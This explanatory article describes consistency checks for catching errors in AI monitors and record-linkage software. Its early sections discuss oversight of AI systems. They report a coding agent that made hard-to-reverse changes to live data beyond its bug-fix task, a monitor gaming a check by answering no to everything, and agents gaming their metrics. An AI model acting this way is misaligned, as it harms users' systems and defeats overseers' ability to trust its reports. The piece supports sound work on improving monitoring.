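# Using global consistency constraints to catch errors in automated AI monitors

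## What an impossible set of verdicts proves

Consistency checking can find errors in an automated system's output when nobody has the right answers to compare it with. The checker looks for answers that cannot all be true, such as one patient lying in two hospitals at the same hour, or three rivals for one seat each having a 50 per cent chance of winning it. The method is of particular interest for monitors, which are automated systems that label, score or compare the behaviour or outputs of other systems. Many monitors are now language models. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), for example, the monitor reads the full record of a session in which a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) worked for a user, then scores the agent's conduct from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). A monitor's output on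 a single case is a verdict, which can be a score, a label, a probability or a preference.

Scoring a monitor in the ordinary way requires ground truth, meaning the correct answers, which are often unavailable. Having human experts review every session may cost too much. Nobody can look up the correct answer to a forecast about 2035 before then, and some predictions can never be checked. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that when a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can verify a prediction that the suspect would reoffend if released. Humans also cannot assess some work, such as a single move by a chess program that plays better than any person.

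A second monitor can grade the first, but then somebody has to grade the second. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) calls this an infinite monitoring chain. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes the same problem in practice, where training a well-calibrated monitor requires labels and producing those labels requires a well-calibrated monitor. Apollo addresses this by planting known failures in real coding sessions and telling the labelling models what was planted, which makes their job much easier than the monitor's. The staff refined this labelling process until it matched their own judgement in 99 of 100 cases that they reviewed by hand. This is a real improvement, but a monitor's score still measures its agreement with other models.

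Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because related models make related mistakes. When Apollo Research compared how 16 models ranked the same sessions, the rankings of Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a correlation of 0.93, while no model's ranking correlated above 0.90 with the reference labels. Disagreement is more useful, because two graders who differ on a question with one right answer cannot both be perfect. Corrada-Emmanuel's *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) points out that when two graders agree on everything, their agreement doesn't logically rule out anything, including the possibility that both are wrong throughout.

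### A key that works once

Suppose a server accepts a digital key only once, and three agents, A, B and C, all had access to it. A monitor reads each agent's log separately and decides whether that agent used the key. At most one "yes" can be correct. This rule is a consistency constraint, meaning that every correct set of verdicts must satisfy it, no matter which agent used the key or whether any did.

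The monitor's verdicts are yes, yes, no. They break the constraint, and a set of verdicts that does so is a violation. At least one of the three is wrong, and anyone can establish this without opening a log. What nobody can establish from the violation alone is which one. Four histories are compatible with the rule, and each implies a different set of mistakes:

| Who used the key | Correct verdicts for A, B, C | Errors in "yes, yes, no" |
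|---|---|---|
| Nobody | no, no, no | 2 (A and B) |
| A | yes, no, no | 1 (B) |
| B | no, yes, no | 1 (A) |
| C | no, no, yes | 3 (all) |

Now suppose that B used the key and the monitor's verdicts are yes, no, no. Two of the three are wrong, because the monitor flagged A instead of B. The list still contains exactly one yes, so it satisfies the constraint and the check doesn't detect the errors. A blind spot is a pattern of wrong verdicts that satisfies every constraint checked.

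The rule about the key has a second weakness. Only too many yes answers can break it, so a monitor that answers no about every agent will never break it, however many thefts it misses.

### Counting the errors

Fluri and colleagues give the general form of such rules. If a group of inputs stands in some relation P, then the correct answers, though unknown, must stand in some relation Q. If the model's answers do not satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong.

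One can get a number out of this as well as an alarm. Let W be the set of all verdict lists that could be true. For the key, W holds four of the eight possible lists. For any two lists v and w, let d(v, w) be the number of places in which they differ. The distance from v to W, written d(v, W), is the smallest value of d(v, w) for any w in W, or in plain words the fewest verdicts that someone would have to change to make the list possible. If the constraint holds, the true list t is itself a member of W, and it cannot be nearer to v than the nearest member is. Hence

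d(v, t) ≥ d(v, W).

The left side is the unknown number of errors the monitor made, but the right side can be computed without ground truth. For "yes, yes, no" the distance is 1, and for "yes, yes, yes" it is 2. If a hundred agents had access to the key and the monitor's verdict was yes for forty of them, at least 39 verdicts are wrong. An auditor can run the same count on a long log, although finding the fewest verdicts to change takes more work where many constraints overlap.

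The distance is only a lower bound on the number of errors, and the true number can be much higher. If C used the key, "yes, yes, no" contains three errors, but the bound is still 1. Even when the distance is zero, the verdicts can contain any number of errors that the blind spot allows.

The checker does not need to be as capable as the system it tests. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays above human level and rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a position with no pawns and no castling does not change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions and compared the ratings of each one under rotation and reflection. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. When two ratings differ that much, a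 beginner can tell that at least one must be badly wrong, even without knowing which.

The number of violations found also depends on the search method. When the same researchers replaced random positions with ones that a genetic algorithm had bred to make the ratings diverge as far as possible, they found up to nine times as many violations. Finding no violations in random positions would therefore have been weak evidence about the program's worst mistakes.

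### The comparison with error-correcting codes

Engineers worked out the mathematics of this problem long before AI monitors existed. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) describes two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories built for the US Army's test site at Aberdeen Proving Grounds. Early on, about two or three of their 8,900 relays failed each day. The machines checked themselves, so a failure stopped the calculation instead of corrupting it. The simplest check of this type is the parity check. The sender adds a digit to a string of 0s and 1s so that the number of 1s is even. If one digit flips in transmission, the number becomes odd and the receiver can detect the error, but if two digits flip, the number is even again and the damaged string passes.

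Hamming's general result depends on the minimum distance between valid strings, which is the smallest number of places in which any two of them differ. If the minimum distance is at least two, any single error produces an invalid string and can be detected. If it is at least three, the receiver can also locate and correct a single error. If it is one, a single error may go undetected.

The rule that at most one agent used the key falls into this last, worst class. "No, no, no" and "yes, no, no" are both possible and differ in one place, so a single false accusation can go undetected. If the server's record shows that somebody used the key, then exactly one agent did, so "no, no, no" drops out of W and the three remaining lists differ from one another in two places each. Any one error can then be detected, and so can a monitor that always answers no. The switch of blame from B to A still goes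 undetected, because it consists of two errors that turn one possible list into another. The textbook chapter *Error-correcting codes* proves that this is unavoidable, because if two valid strings differ in k places, k errors can change one into the other and the recipient has no reason to suspect it.

Unlike the designer of a code, who can choose valid strings that are far apart, the auditor of a monitor can't choose W and can only make it smaller by finding further facts, such as the server's record. Longer strings also make the auditor's task harder. Hamming calculated that a string long enough to contain one error on average has a probability of about 0.37 of arriving intact and about 0.18 of arriving with exactly two errors, so roughly a third of the strings that pass a parity check at that length are wrong.

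### Pairs, whole sets and the smallest repair

A local check compares verdicts two at a time, while a global check looks at the whole set. If exactly one of the three agents used the key and the monitor answers no for all of them, the three verdicts can't all be true. But any two of them can be, because the third agent may have used the key, so a checker that only compares pairs will miss the error.

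Statisticians who clean survey data met a related difficulty, because the rules they write down may imply others that nobody wrote down. Fellegi and Holt (1976), in *A Systematic Approach to Automatic Edit and Imputation*, give the example of a person recorded as under 15, married, and the spouse of the head of the household. The written rules are that nobody under 15 has ever been married, and that nobody who is not now married is the head's spouse. The record breaks only the first rule, and the obvious fix is to change "married" to "single". But that breaks the second rule, as does every other marital status. Together the two rules imply a third, that nobody under 15 is the head's spouse, which shows that changing the age alone will fix the record. A checker who could see the person's age and relationship to the head, but not the marital status, would need the implied rule to notice any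 problem.

Fellegi and Holt's principle was to satisfy all the rules by changing as few fields as possible. This keeps most of the original data and, they argued, is likely to identify the fields that are wrong, provided that errors are rare. Most automatic editing in official statistics still relies on it, but the smallest repair may not be the correct one. According to *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization*, evaluations at Statistics Netherlands found systematic differences between automatic and manual editing of the same business data. Human editors would sometimes swap the figures for a cost and the matching revenue, or move part of an amount from one field to another, which changes two fields where the algorithm would have changed fewer. The human editors may not always have been right either, but a monitor that attributes one agent's act to another makes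 the same kind of double error, and an auditor who assumes the smallest repair will tend to misread it. The distance therefore gives the minimum number of wrong verdicts without identifying them.

### When the constraint is the weak part

The discussion so far has assumed hard constraints, which rule out the impossible, but a constraint can also be soft and flag what is implausible. Scholtus, in an article on the automatic editing of business data, gives an example of each. Profit equals turnover minus costs by definition, so any record that breaks this rule contains an error. Profit above 60 per cent of turnover is suspicious, but an occasional firm does have a margin that high. Scholtus criticises existing algorithms for either treating soft rules as hard, which marked correct figures as errors, or leaving them out, which missed errors that a human editor would have queried.

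For a monitor, the distance bound therefore holds only for hard constraints. Breaking a soft constraint, such as "two agents seldom open the same secret file within a minute of each other", may be a good reason to look at a log. But forty violations do not prove a single error unless someone knows how often agents really open the same file that close together.

For this reason, Fluri and colleagues used mostly hard constraints, accepting that they would find fewer errors so that they could trust the ones they found. Some of their checks still relied on pairs of questions that a language model had reworded. They screened the pairs by hand but concede that the questions in a few pairs may differ slightly in meaning.

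A rule that looks hard can also be false. Perhaps the server had a fault and accepted the key twice. Records may show a patient in two hospitals at once because the patient moved between them and a clerk entered the discharge late. A violation therefore proves only that either at least one verdict or the constraint itself is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel makes the same point about graders and answer keys. If two AI judges are compatible with each other and the alarm goes off only when someone adds a supposed answer key, we cannot tell by logic alone whether the judges or the key are wrong.

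### Miscalibration and gaming

A violation doesn't show why the monitor went wrong. One possible cause is miscalibration, a systematic gap between a monitor's stated scores or probabilities and how often it is right. Apollo Research's comparison includes a clear case of scores that run low. An agent asked to fix a bug and write tests then ran a full production pipeline, making hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference label was 8 out of 10. GPT-5.5 scored the session 7, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored it 2 even though it correctly identified the breach.

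Constraints expose only some miscalibration. If a monitor gives each of the three agents a 60 per cent chance of having used the one-use key, the total is 180 per cent, so at least one figure must be too high. If it gives each of them 20 per cent, the figures satisfy the constraint, even if A turns out to be the culprit in every such case for a year. Likewise, a monitor can score every session too low but still put the sessions in the right order, and a check on the order won't detect the error.

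A different problem is gaming, which means shaping behaviour or verdicts to pass a check without being correct. It can be deliberate or a by-product of training. If developers reward a monitor for avoiding violations of the at-most-once rule, it can earn the full reward by answering no to everything. Apollo Research says in its agenda that the AI agents it uses to automate research still game their metrics regularly.

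Improving performance on one check also may not improve it on others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together, as a simple stand-in for training it to be consistent. Its answers to a question and its negation became much more consistent, but its answers to reworded versions of the same question became slightly less so. Auditors therefore have reason to keep some checks out of training, since a monitor can learn to pass the checks it was trained on and still fail the others.

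## Hospital records linked to the wrong patient

Hospitals, disease registries and statistics offices often need to know which of their records describe the same person. For example, adding income and education data from the census to a cancer registry's records can show which social groups get which cancers. Statisticians call this task record linkage, and software does most of it. The software classifies each pair of records it compares as belonging to the same person or to different people, and there is usually no list of correct answers to check the results against. It can join the records of different people (a false match) or leave one person's records apart (a missed match).

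### Match weights and thresholds

When a record's personal number is missing or unreliable, linkage software has to rely on details such as sex, date of birth and address. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) explains the standard method step by step. The method starts from two frequencies for each detail. The first, m, is how often the detail agrees when two records belong to the same person. This is less than 1 because people move house and clerks mistype dates. The second, u, is how often the detail agrees by chance when the records belong to different people. Agreement adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's match weight, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative. The software links the pairs whose total weight exceeds a threshold.

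Statistics New Zealand's *Documentation of the Process and Results of Linking Cancer Data* (2008) gives the frequencies for a project that linked cancer registrations to census records, with no names in either file. The weights in the last two columns follow from those frequencies.

| Detail | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
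| Day of birth | 0.97 | 0.033 | +4.9 | −5.0 |
| Month of birth | 0.98 | 0.083 | +3.6 | −5.5 |
| Year of birth | 0.99 | 0.013 | +6.3 | −6.6 |
| Country of birth | 0.85 | 0.4 | +1.1 | −2.0 |

A pair that agrees on all five has a weight of 16.8. If the day of birth differs, the weight drops to 6.9. The statisticians also compared ethnicity, which shifts these totals. They set the main threshold at 12.99 for people counted in the 2001 census. That year's files allowed about 300 billion possible pairs, so the software started with pairs from the same small census district.

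A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones. Choosing it well requires knowing which pairs truly match, and Sayers and colleagues point out that this is rarely known. The software's own probabilities are not a reliable substitute, because linkage programs tend to overstate them, as Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025) warn in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*. This miscalibration makes false matches look rarer than they are. If a program's links have an average probability of 0.98, for example, the implied share of false matches is 2 per cent, but the actual share is higher if the probabilities are overstated. An auditor therefore needs a way to estimate errors that doesn't depend on the software's confidence.

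### Two studies that had the answers

Occasionally, researchers can check linked records against a second source that shows the correct matches. In English hospital data, researchers had linked babies' birth records to their mothers' delivery records using details such as the hospital, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy. In *A guide to evaluating linkage quality for the analysis of linked data*, Harron, Doidge and colleagues (2017) checked these links against records from 15 maternity units whose own systems listed the mother's and baby's NHS numbers (national patient numbers) together. Of 72,817 babies, the software had linked 71,884 to the right mother and 636 to the wrong one, and had left 297 unlinked. About a fifth of the wrongly matched babies were twins or other multiple births, compared with 2.7 per cent of the correctly matched ones.

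The same hospital data carry a patient identifier, the HESID, which is meant to link all of one person's admissions. *Combining deterministic and probabilistic matching to reduce data linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) reports that the algorithm behind it had a false-match rate of 0.2 per cent and a missed-match rate of 4.1 per cent on records from children's intensive care. Their earlier study, *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data when applying a pseudonymisation algorithm*, divides these errors into 176 false matches, in which records from different children were linked, and 3,609 missed ones. In 110 of the false matches, the two records agreed on sex, date of birth and postcode but not on NHS number. In another 38, even the NHS numbers agreed.

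### Histories that cannot happen

An auditor without an answer key can check whether the linked records are consistent with each other. Nobody is admitted to hospital after dying or spends the same night in two hospitals, and a man's history should not include giving birth. Each record in an impossible history may look ordinary on its own, but if all of them are accurate, at least one belongs to someone else.

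The number of false matches these rules catch depends on how often two different people's records contradict each other. Suppose the software attached maternity records to patients without checking their sex, and half the patients were men. About half of the false matches would then give a man a maternity record, and the auditor could guess that a similar number of women had received someone else's.

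The HESID algorithm, however, never links two records that differ in sex or date of birth. A rule that flags men with maternity records would therefore catch almost none of its false matches, because the algorithm has already applied much the same test. An auditor learns more from facts the algorithm did not use, such as dates of admission and death.

Twins of the same sex can be hard to tell apart in hospital records because they share a date of birth and usually an address and a family doctor. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* reports that only the NHS number and the hospital's own patient number could distinguish them in its data. After reviewing pairs by hand, the researchers accepted a link if its match weight exceeded 22.8 and neither number conflicted between the records. If the NHS numbers differed, they required a weight above 35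 and no sign of a multiple birth. When software merges twins' records by mistake, the combined record looks like that of one child with somewhat more hospital visits than usual. A check for overlapping stays would catch the error only if both twins were in hospital at the same time.

### Records planted to match nobody

An auditor can give the software a task in which every link is wrong, rather than wait for an impossible history to turn up. For example, the auditor could have it compare the records of 10,000 people who attended a clinic this year with the deaths registered ten years ago. All of these people are alive, so if the software makes 50 links, all 50 are false, or one for every 200 people. Researchers who compare 20,000 similar patients with the same deaths should then expect up to about 100 false matches.

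The two groups of patients have to be similar. People who attended a clinic this year may be younger than the patients in the study, or have more up-to-date addresses. The death file also has to be a similar size, because the chance of a coincidental match rises with the number of candidates.

Karmel and Gibson (2007), in *Event-based record linkage in health and aged care services data*, estimated how often false matches would occur by chance when they used Australian records without names to match people leaving hospital to people entering residential aged care. If 10 people leave hospital and 5 enter care in the same region on the same day, there are 50 pairs to compare. If birth dates are spread evenly over 15 years, or about 5,480 days, the expected number of pairs that share a birth date by chance is 50/5,480, or about 0.009. These coincidences add up over many days. Karmel and Gibson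 estimated that, of the hospital departures with a match, at most 1.7 per cent would have a false one in a region with 10,000 people of each sex, and at most 5.9 per cent in a region with 35,000 of each sex. Their calculation assumes accurate records, so it leaves out false matches caused by recording errors.

Robach and colleagues plant invented people instead of living ones. Their method uses a program that studies the larger of the two files and generates synthetic records with the same mix of birth years, postcodes and so on. The auditor adds these to the file and runs the linkage as usual. No synthetic record has a true match, so any link to one is false. The estimated share of false matches among the real links is

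(links to synthetic records × real records ÷ synthetic records) ÷ links to real records.

Suppose the larger file holds 100,000 real records and the auditor adds 10,000 synthetic ones. The software makes 8,000 links to real records and 60 to synthetic ones. Because there are ten times as many real records as synthetic ones, the auditor expects ten times as many false links to them, which is 600, or 7.5 per cent of the 8,000. Robach and colleagues recommend adding only a tenth as many synthetic records as real ones, to avoid disturbing the linkage, and repeating the test with fresh records.

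They developed the method with a Dutch birth registry in mind. Researchers had linked siblings in the registry to study premature birth and stillbirth, but had no personal number to confirm the links. The method has the considerable advantage of working with any linkage software, but it assumes that synthetic records attract false matches as often as real ones do. A program that generates people independently will not give a patient a twin at the same address, so the estimate probably misses many false matches between relatives.

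### A person dies only once

Linkage software sometimes produces an impossible result by linking one record to two people. *Assessing record linkage between health care and Vital Statistics databases* describes linking a vital statistics register to a population registry under three different rules. About 2 per cent of the vital statistics records matched more than one person under the first rule, 6 per cent under the second and less than 0.1 per cent under the third. The researchers counted all of these as incorrect. This count leaves out records that matched only one person, but the wrong one.

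Blakely and Salmond (2002), in *Probabilistic record linkage and a method to calculate the positive predictive value*, proposed a way to estimate these hidden errors from the visible duplicates. Suppose the software compares N patients with a register of deaths. A person dies only once, so if the register lists each death once, a patient can have at most one true link. Dasylva and Goussanou (2022), in *Estimating the false negatives due to blocking in record linkage*, extend the method by treating a patient's number of links as the sum of two independent counts. The number of true links is zero or one, and the number of false links follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events. In the simplest version, every patient has the same probability p of a true link and the same expected number of false ones.

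The auditor counts the links, L, and the patients with at least one link, A. The surplus is E = L − A. A patient with two links adds one to the surplus, and a patient with three adds two. Each patient can have at most one true link, so at least E links are false.

To get from this minimum to an estimate of all the false links, F, consider where a false link can land. If the patient already has a true link, it adds one to the surplus. If the patient has no true link, it usually goes unnoticed, because the patient then has a single link like thousands of others. When false links are rare and fall equally often on both kinds of patient, a share p of them lands on patients with a true link. Hence

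E ≈ p × F.

The auditor doesn't know p either. But the true links are all the links minus the false ones, so p is about (L − F)/N. Substituting this gives

E ≈ F × (L − F)/N,

in which only F is unknown. The equation has two solutions, and the smaller one applies if most links are true.

Suppose there are 10,000 patients, of whom 4,996 have one link, 196 have two and 4 have three. Then L is 4,996 + 392 + 12 = 5,400, A is 5,196 and E is 204. The equation gives F ≈ 409, so about 7.6 per cent of the links are false. The model would produce these counts on average from 5,000 true links and 400 false ones, so the approximation is nine too high.

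Many linkage programs keep only the strongest link for each record. Even if the program in this example always kept the true link where there was one, it would remove only the 204 surplus links. About 200 false links would remain because each is its patient's only link. The cleaned file would contain no duplicates, but about 4 per cent of its links would still be wrong.

### When false links do not fall at random

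The estimate assumes that false links fall on patients at random. If each of the 400 false links had fallen on a different patient with no true link, there would be no surplus, and the method would estimate zero false links.

A milder departure also lowers the estimate. Suppose half the patients have poor records, with missing postcodes or mistyped dates. The software finds a true link for 30 per cent of them, compared with 70 per cent of the rest, and all 400 false links fall on this half. The total is still 5,400 links, but the surplus shrinks to about 131 and the estimate to about 250.

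Real records vary in this way. *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* (Harron, Hagger-Johnson and colleagues, 2017) compared 30,000 English hospital records with the national register of patients' details. Children aged five and six had less than half the odds of an error or gap that infants had, mainly because 83 per cent of the infants' records had no postcode.

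Dasylva and Goussanou deal with this by letting p and the rate of false links differ between groups of records, and estimating both for each group. Their test of a related model, which finds duplicates within a single file, gives some idea of how well such estimates work. In *A New Model for the Automated Identification of Duplicate Records* (2022), they applied it to 100 synthetic populations of a million people, with surnames and birth dates based on US census data. Because they knew which links were correct, they could measure the error in the model's estimate of the share of correct links. When one person in fifty had a duplicate record, this estimate was off by less than 1 per cent for rare surnames but by 28 per cent for the most common. When one in ten did, it was off by only about 1 per cent even for the most common surnames. The model therefore works worst where true matches are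 scarce and chance matches are common.

Statistics New Zealand applied Blakely and Salmond's method to each round of its cancer linkage and used the results to choose thresholds. In *Linkage of Census and Cancer Registrations, 1981-2004*, Atkinson, Shaw and colleagues (2010) report that the project linked between 73 and 82 per cent of eligible cancer patients, depending on the census. They estimate that 95.2 to 96.9 per cent of these links were true, which implies roughly 2,000 false links among 68,000 for the 2001 census. The project shows that the method is practical on a national scale, but nobody had a set of known correct links to check the estimates against. The statisticians also could not apply the method to links they added later through a separate review.

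### Missed matches leave no trace

Rules about impossible histories and duplicate deaths detect only links that should not exist. A missed match splits one patient's history into two records, and if the full history was possible, each part is also possible and breaks no rule, so software that never linked any records would pass every check.

Missed matches can still distort research. As *Prevalence of Down's Syndrome in England, 1998–2013* explains, they give one patient several identifiers, so a researcher who counts identifiers may count the same person more than once. They also make readmissions look like first admissions. Harron and Hagger-Johnson's team simulated hospital data in which 8.8 per cent of patients were readmitted within a year. When 30 per cent of NHS numbers were missing or wrong, standard linkage gave an estimate of 7.4 per cent. The estimate fell to 6.9 per cent when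 the records with those faults tended to have other faults too.

A different kind of rule, one that requires a link to exist, can reveal some missed matches. Every baby has a mother, so the 297 babies left without one in the maternity study could be identified as missed matches without an answer key. The 636 babies linked to the wrong mother were also missing their link to the right one, but the rule doesn't reveal these errors because each baby has exactly one mother, as required. The rule therefore reveals fewer than a third of the 933 missed matches. Dasylva and Goussanou make the same point about a register that lists everyone once. A person with no link certainly has a missed match, while a person with one link has either no error or two, a false match and a missed one.

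### When the records break the rule

The rules so far have been true, but correctly linked records can break a rule that seems sensible. In Australian data, for instance, a person can be recorded in a care home and a hospital at the same time, because permanent residents keep their place while they are in hospital. Karmel and Gibson counted 70,000 such episodes of hospital leave in 2001–02. An auditor who treated each overlap as proof of a false match would raise tens of thousands of false alarms a year.

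Correctly linked stays also overlap when clerks enter a discharge late. The auditor could ignore one-day overlaps, but would then miss wrongly linked records from different patients whose stays overlapped by a day. This matters because many hospital stays are short.

Wrong dates of death are more troublesome. If a patient dies on 30 March and a clerk enters 3 March, an admission on 10 March will appear to come after death, even though the link is correct. If the auditor then breaks the link between the patient and the death record, a survival study will count a dead person as alive.

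Personal numbers can be wrong too, including those used to check links. *Accuracy of Probabilistic Linkage Using the Enhanced Matching System* describes a test in which researchers linked disease notifications to laboratory records without using NHS numbers, then used those numbers to check the result. Two of the 1,068 links failed this check. In both, the records agreed on first name, surname, date of birth, sex and address, which suggests that someone had recorded an NHS number wrongly. If so, the software made no false matches in this test, and both apparent errors came from the NHS numbers used to check it.

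The duplicate method is especially sensitive to such faults. It assumes that each person appears only once in each file, which depends on earlier linkage. Statistics New Zealand had to combine the records of people with several cancer registrations before it could start. In the example with 10,000 patients, suppose the register lists 50 of the deaths twice and the software links both entries to the right patient. The surplus rises from 204 to 254, and the estimate of false links rises from 409 to about 515. Each unnoticed duplicate adds about two false links to the estimate, even though the extra links are correct.

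An auditor can measure how often correctly linked records break a rule by applying the rule to links known to be correct, such as those that hospital staff have confirmed with the patient. If 1,000 of these links produce 3 overlapping stays and 1,000 ordinary links produce 10, then about 7 of the 10 probably come from false matches. The true number may be lower, since patients with confirmed links are likely to have better records than the rest.

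## Record matchers whose matches do not chain together

A shop that merges product lists from 24 websites can check its links against a rule that follows from the meaning of "same", even though it has no dates of death or admission to use. If listing A describes the same camera as listing B, and B the same camera as C, then A and C also describe the same camera.

Computer scientists call the shop's task entity resolution. A model, often a language model, usually judges two records at a time, and a program then joins the matching records into groups. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) states two rules for the verdicts. The first, transitivity, is the rule about the cameras. Under the second, anti-transitivity, if A is the same as B, and B is different from C, then A is different from C. The model judges each pair separately, so its verdicts can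 break either rule, just as an AI judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

*ZeroER* (Wu, Chaba and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from two restaurant guides. Fodor's lists both the café and the dining room of the Ritz-Carlton in Buckhead, Atlanta, while Zagat lists the café. Both Fodor's entries look so much like the Zagat entry that a matcher tends to accept both matches. Together, the matches imply that the café and the dining room are the same restaurant. If Fodor's lists each restaurant only once, one of the matches must be false. *Gollum* (2022), an answer key for matching entries across wikis, relies on the same reasoning. If a group of linked entries contains two from the same wiki, at least one of the links is wrong.

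### Three impossible verdicts out of eight

Three records form three pairs, and a yes or no on each pair gives eight possible sets of verdicts. Five of them describe a possible grouping: all three records are the same, all three differ, or one of the three pairs matches and the remaining record stands alone. The other three have two yeses and one no, which cannot all be correct.

These impossible sets are easy to overlook. In *The Expected Optimal Labeling Order Problem for Crowdsourced Joins and Entity Resolution*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2014) used the eight cases to explain a mistake in their earlier work. They had calculated that people would need to judge an average of 2.25 of the three pairs if software deduced the rest. But they had treated the pairs as independent, which assigned probability to impossible cases. Without those cases the average is 2.4, and their proof that their method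 was optimal fails.

How often errors produce an impossible set of verdicts (two yeses and a no) depends on which records are actually the same. Suppose a matcher gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If all three records are the same, the correct verdicts are all yes, and exactly one error makes the set impossible. If all three differ, the correct verdicts are all no, and it takes exactly two errors. If only A and B are the same, the set is impossible when the matcher judges that pair correctly and gets exactly one of the others wrong, or when it gets all three wrong.

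| Truth | Probability of a violation | At e = 5% | Share of sets with errors that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 3e(1 − e)² | 13.5% | 95% |
| Two the same | 2e(1 − e)² + e³ | 9.0% | 63% |
| All three different | 3e²(1 − e) | 0.7% | 5% |

In every row, the matcher makes at least one error in 14.3 per cent of cases. The check detects nearly all of these when the records are the same and hardly any when they differ. An auditor therefore can't work out the error rate from the violation rate alone. If 0.7 per cent of triples break the rule, the matcher could be wrong about 5 per cent of pairs or about 0.24 per cent, depending on how many records really match.

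A consistency check can't detect a single false match between two otherwise unmatched records, because "yes, no, no" is a possible grouping. It can detect the error only if one of the two records also has a true match that contradicts it, as the café did. Many records have no true match. *ICE-ID* (Hora de Carvalho, Popov and colleagues, 2025) presents Icelandic census records from 1703 to 1920 in which 53 per cent of the 226,864 identified people appear in only one census. If a matcher confuses two of these people and makes no other mistake about them, its verdicts remain consistent.

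Impossible patient histories exposed false matches but not missed ones. Transitivity does expose a missed match if the matcher has linked both records to a third. But a matcher that answers yes to every pair, or no to every pair, still passes this check.

### When errors agree with each other

The calculation assumes independent errors, but a matcher's errors on similar records are often correlated. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, studied language models that add each new record to an existing group. They used records of French companies that had won public contracts, with official company numbers as the answer key. Each model saw one to sixteen records of one company and had to decide whether another record belonged to the same company.

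The models accepted new records more readily as the group grew. When the new record came from a different company with a similar name, Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted it in 0.5 per cent of cases when shown one record from the group and in 24.5 per cent when shown sixteen. It also accepted more of the records that did belong, up from 11 per cent to 71. For the six open-weight models, the researchers could separate the ability to tell companies apart from the general tendency to accept records. That ability improved only slightly, and most of the change came from a greater tendency to accept.

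One false match also made the next more likely. Han and colleagues replaced one of four genuine records with a record from another company, then offered the model a second record from that company. Qwen2.5-32B accepted it 55 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent when all four records were genuine. All six open-weight models showed the same effect.

Errors of this kind are harder to detect because they are consistent with each other. Suppose A is one company and B₁ and B₂ are two records of another. If the matcher judges each pair wrongly 5 per cent of the time, independently, its verdicts break transitivity 9.0 per cent of the time. Now suppose it always treats B₁ and B₂ alike, so that it falsely matches A with both or with neither. Its verdicts then break transitivity only if it matches A with both and fails to match B₁ with B₂, which happens 0.25 per cent of the time.

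A matcher that assigns records directly to groups doesn't produce verdicts on pairs, so its output can't violate transitivity. To check for violations, an auditor would have to query it about pairs separately.

The results depend on the data. For Czech and Bulgarian companies whose records included a full address, showing the matcher more records did not make false matches more common, because one record was usually enough to identify the company. But a false match already in the group still made the next one more likely in 11 of 12 tests.

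### Testing the matches that a matcher implies

Matchers usually judge only the likeliest pairs. A matcher that links record A to B and B to C may never compare A with C, so many contradictions go unnoticed. *TransClean* (De Meer Pardo and Braschler, 2025) describes a method that makes the missing comparison.

TransClean builds a match graph, in which each record is a point and each match is a line between two points. Records connected by a path of lines form a group, because transitivity implies that they all refer to the same thing. Two records in a group with no direct line between them are an implied match. TransClean runs the matcher on these implied matches, and each one the matcher rejects is a contradiction.

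In a test on artificial company records, a matcher called CLER accepted 213,000 pairs. These implied another 69,000 matches, but CLER rejected 48,500 of those.

CLER could reject 48,500 implied matches without having made that many false links, because one false link between two groups of five records creates 24 false implied matches. It also rejected some true matches. Given the precision (the share of matches that are correct) that De Meer Pardo and Braschler report, about 5,000 of the direct matches and 30,000 of the implied ones were false. Even if CLER rejected all 30,000, some 18,000 of its rejections were of true matches.

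TransClean therefore starts with the groups that have the most rejections. In each group, it selects the smallest set of links whose removal would split the group, along with links on the shortest paths between records that the matcher classified as different. If two records really are different, at least one link on any path between them must be false. A person or another model labels the selected links, and TransClean removes the false ones and trains the matcher further on the labels.

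The retrained matcher then classifies the implied matches again. If it rejects more of a group's implied matches than it accepts, TransClean splits the group at its smallest cut without consulting the labeller. TransClean repeats the cycle five times and keeps splitting until no such group is left. If a group still contains any rejected match, the labeller checks all its links.

Splitting a group can remove true matches. In a chain of four records with a false link in the middle, removing any of the three links splits the chain, and two of those links are true. TransClean finally reconsiders the unlabelled links it removed. It restores a link if the matcher accepts both the link and every implied match that restoring it would create. It sends doubtful links to the labeller until the labelling budget runs out.

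The table shows the results when the labels came from the answer key, which stands in for a careful human reviewer. F1 combines precision with recall (the share of true matches found), and a perfect score is 1. The scores count implied matches as well as direct ones. DistilBERT is a small language model trained as a matcher.

| Data | Matcher | F1 before | F1 after | False matches removed | True matches removed |
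|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | CLER | 0.87 | 0.92 | 78% | 2% |
| Companies | DistilBERT | 0.00 | 0.69 | 96% | 36% |
| Songs | DistilBERT | 0.92 | 0.98 | 56% | 0% |
| Shop products | DistilBERT | 0.02 | 0.64 | 87% | 12% |
| Computer screens | DistilBERT | 0.38 | 0.41 | 57% | 8% |
| Cameras | DistilBERT | 0.12 | 0.12 | 76% | 0% |
| Cameras | CLER | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50% | 0% |

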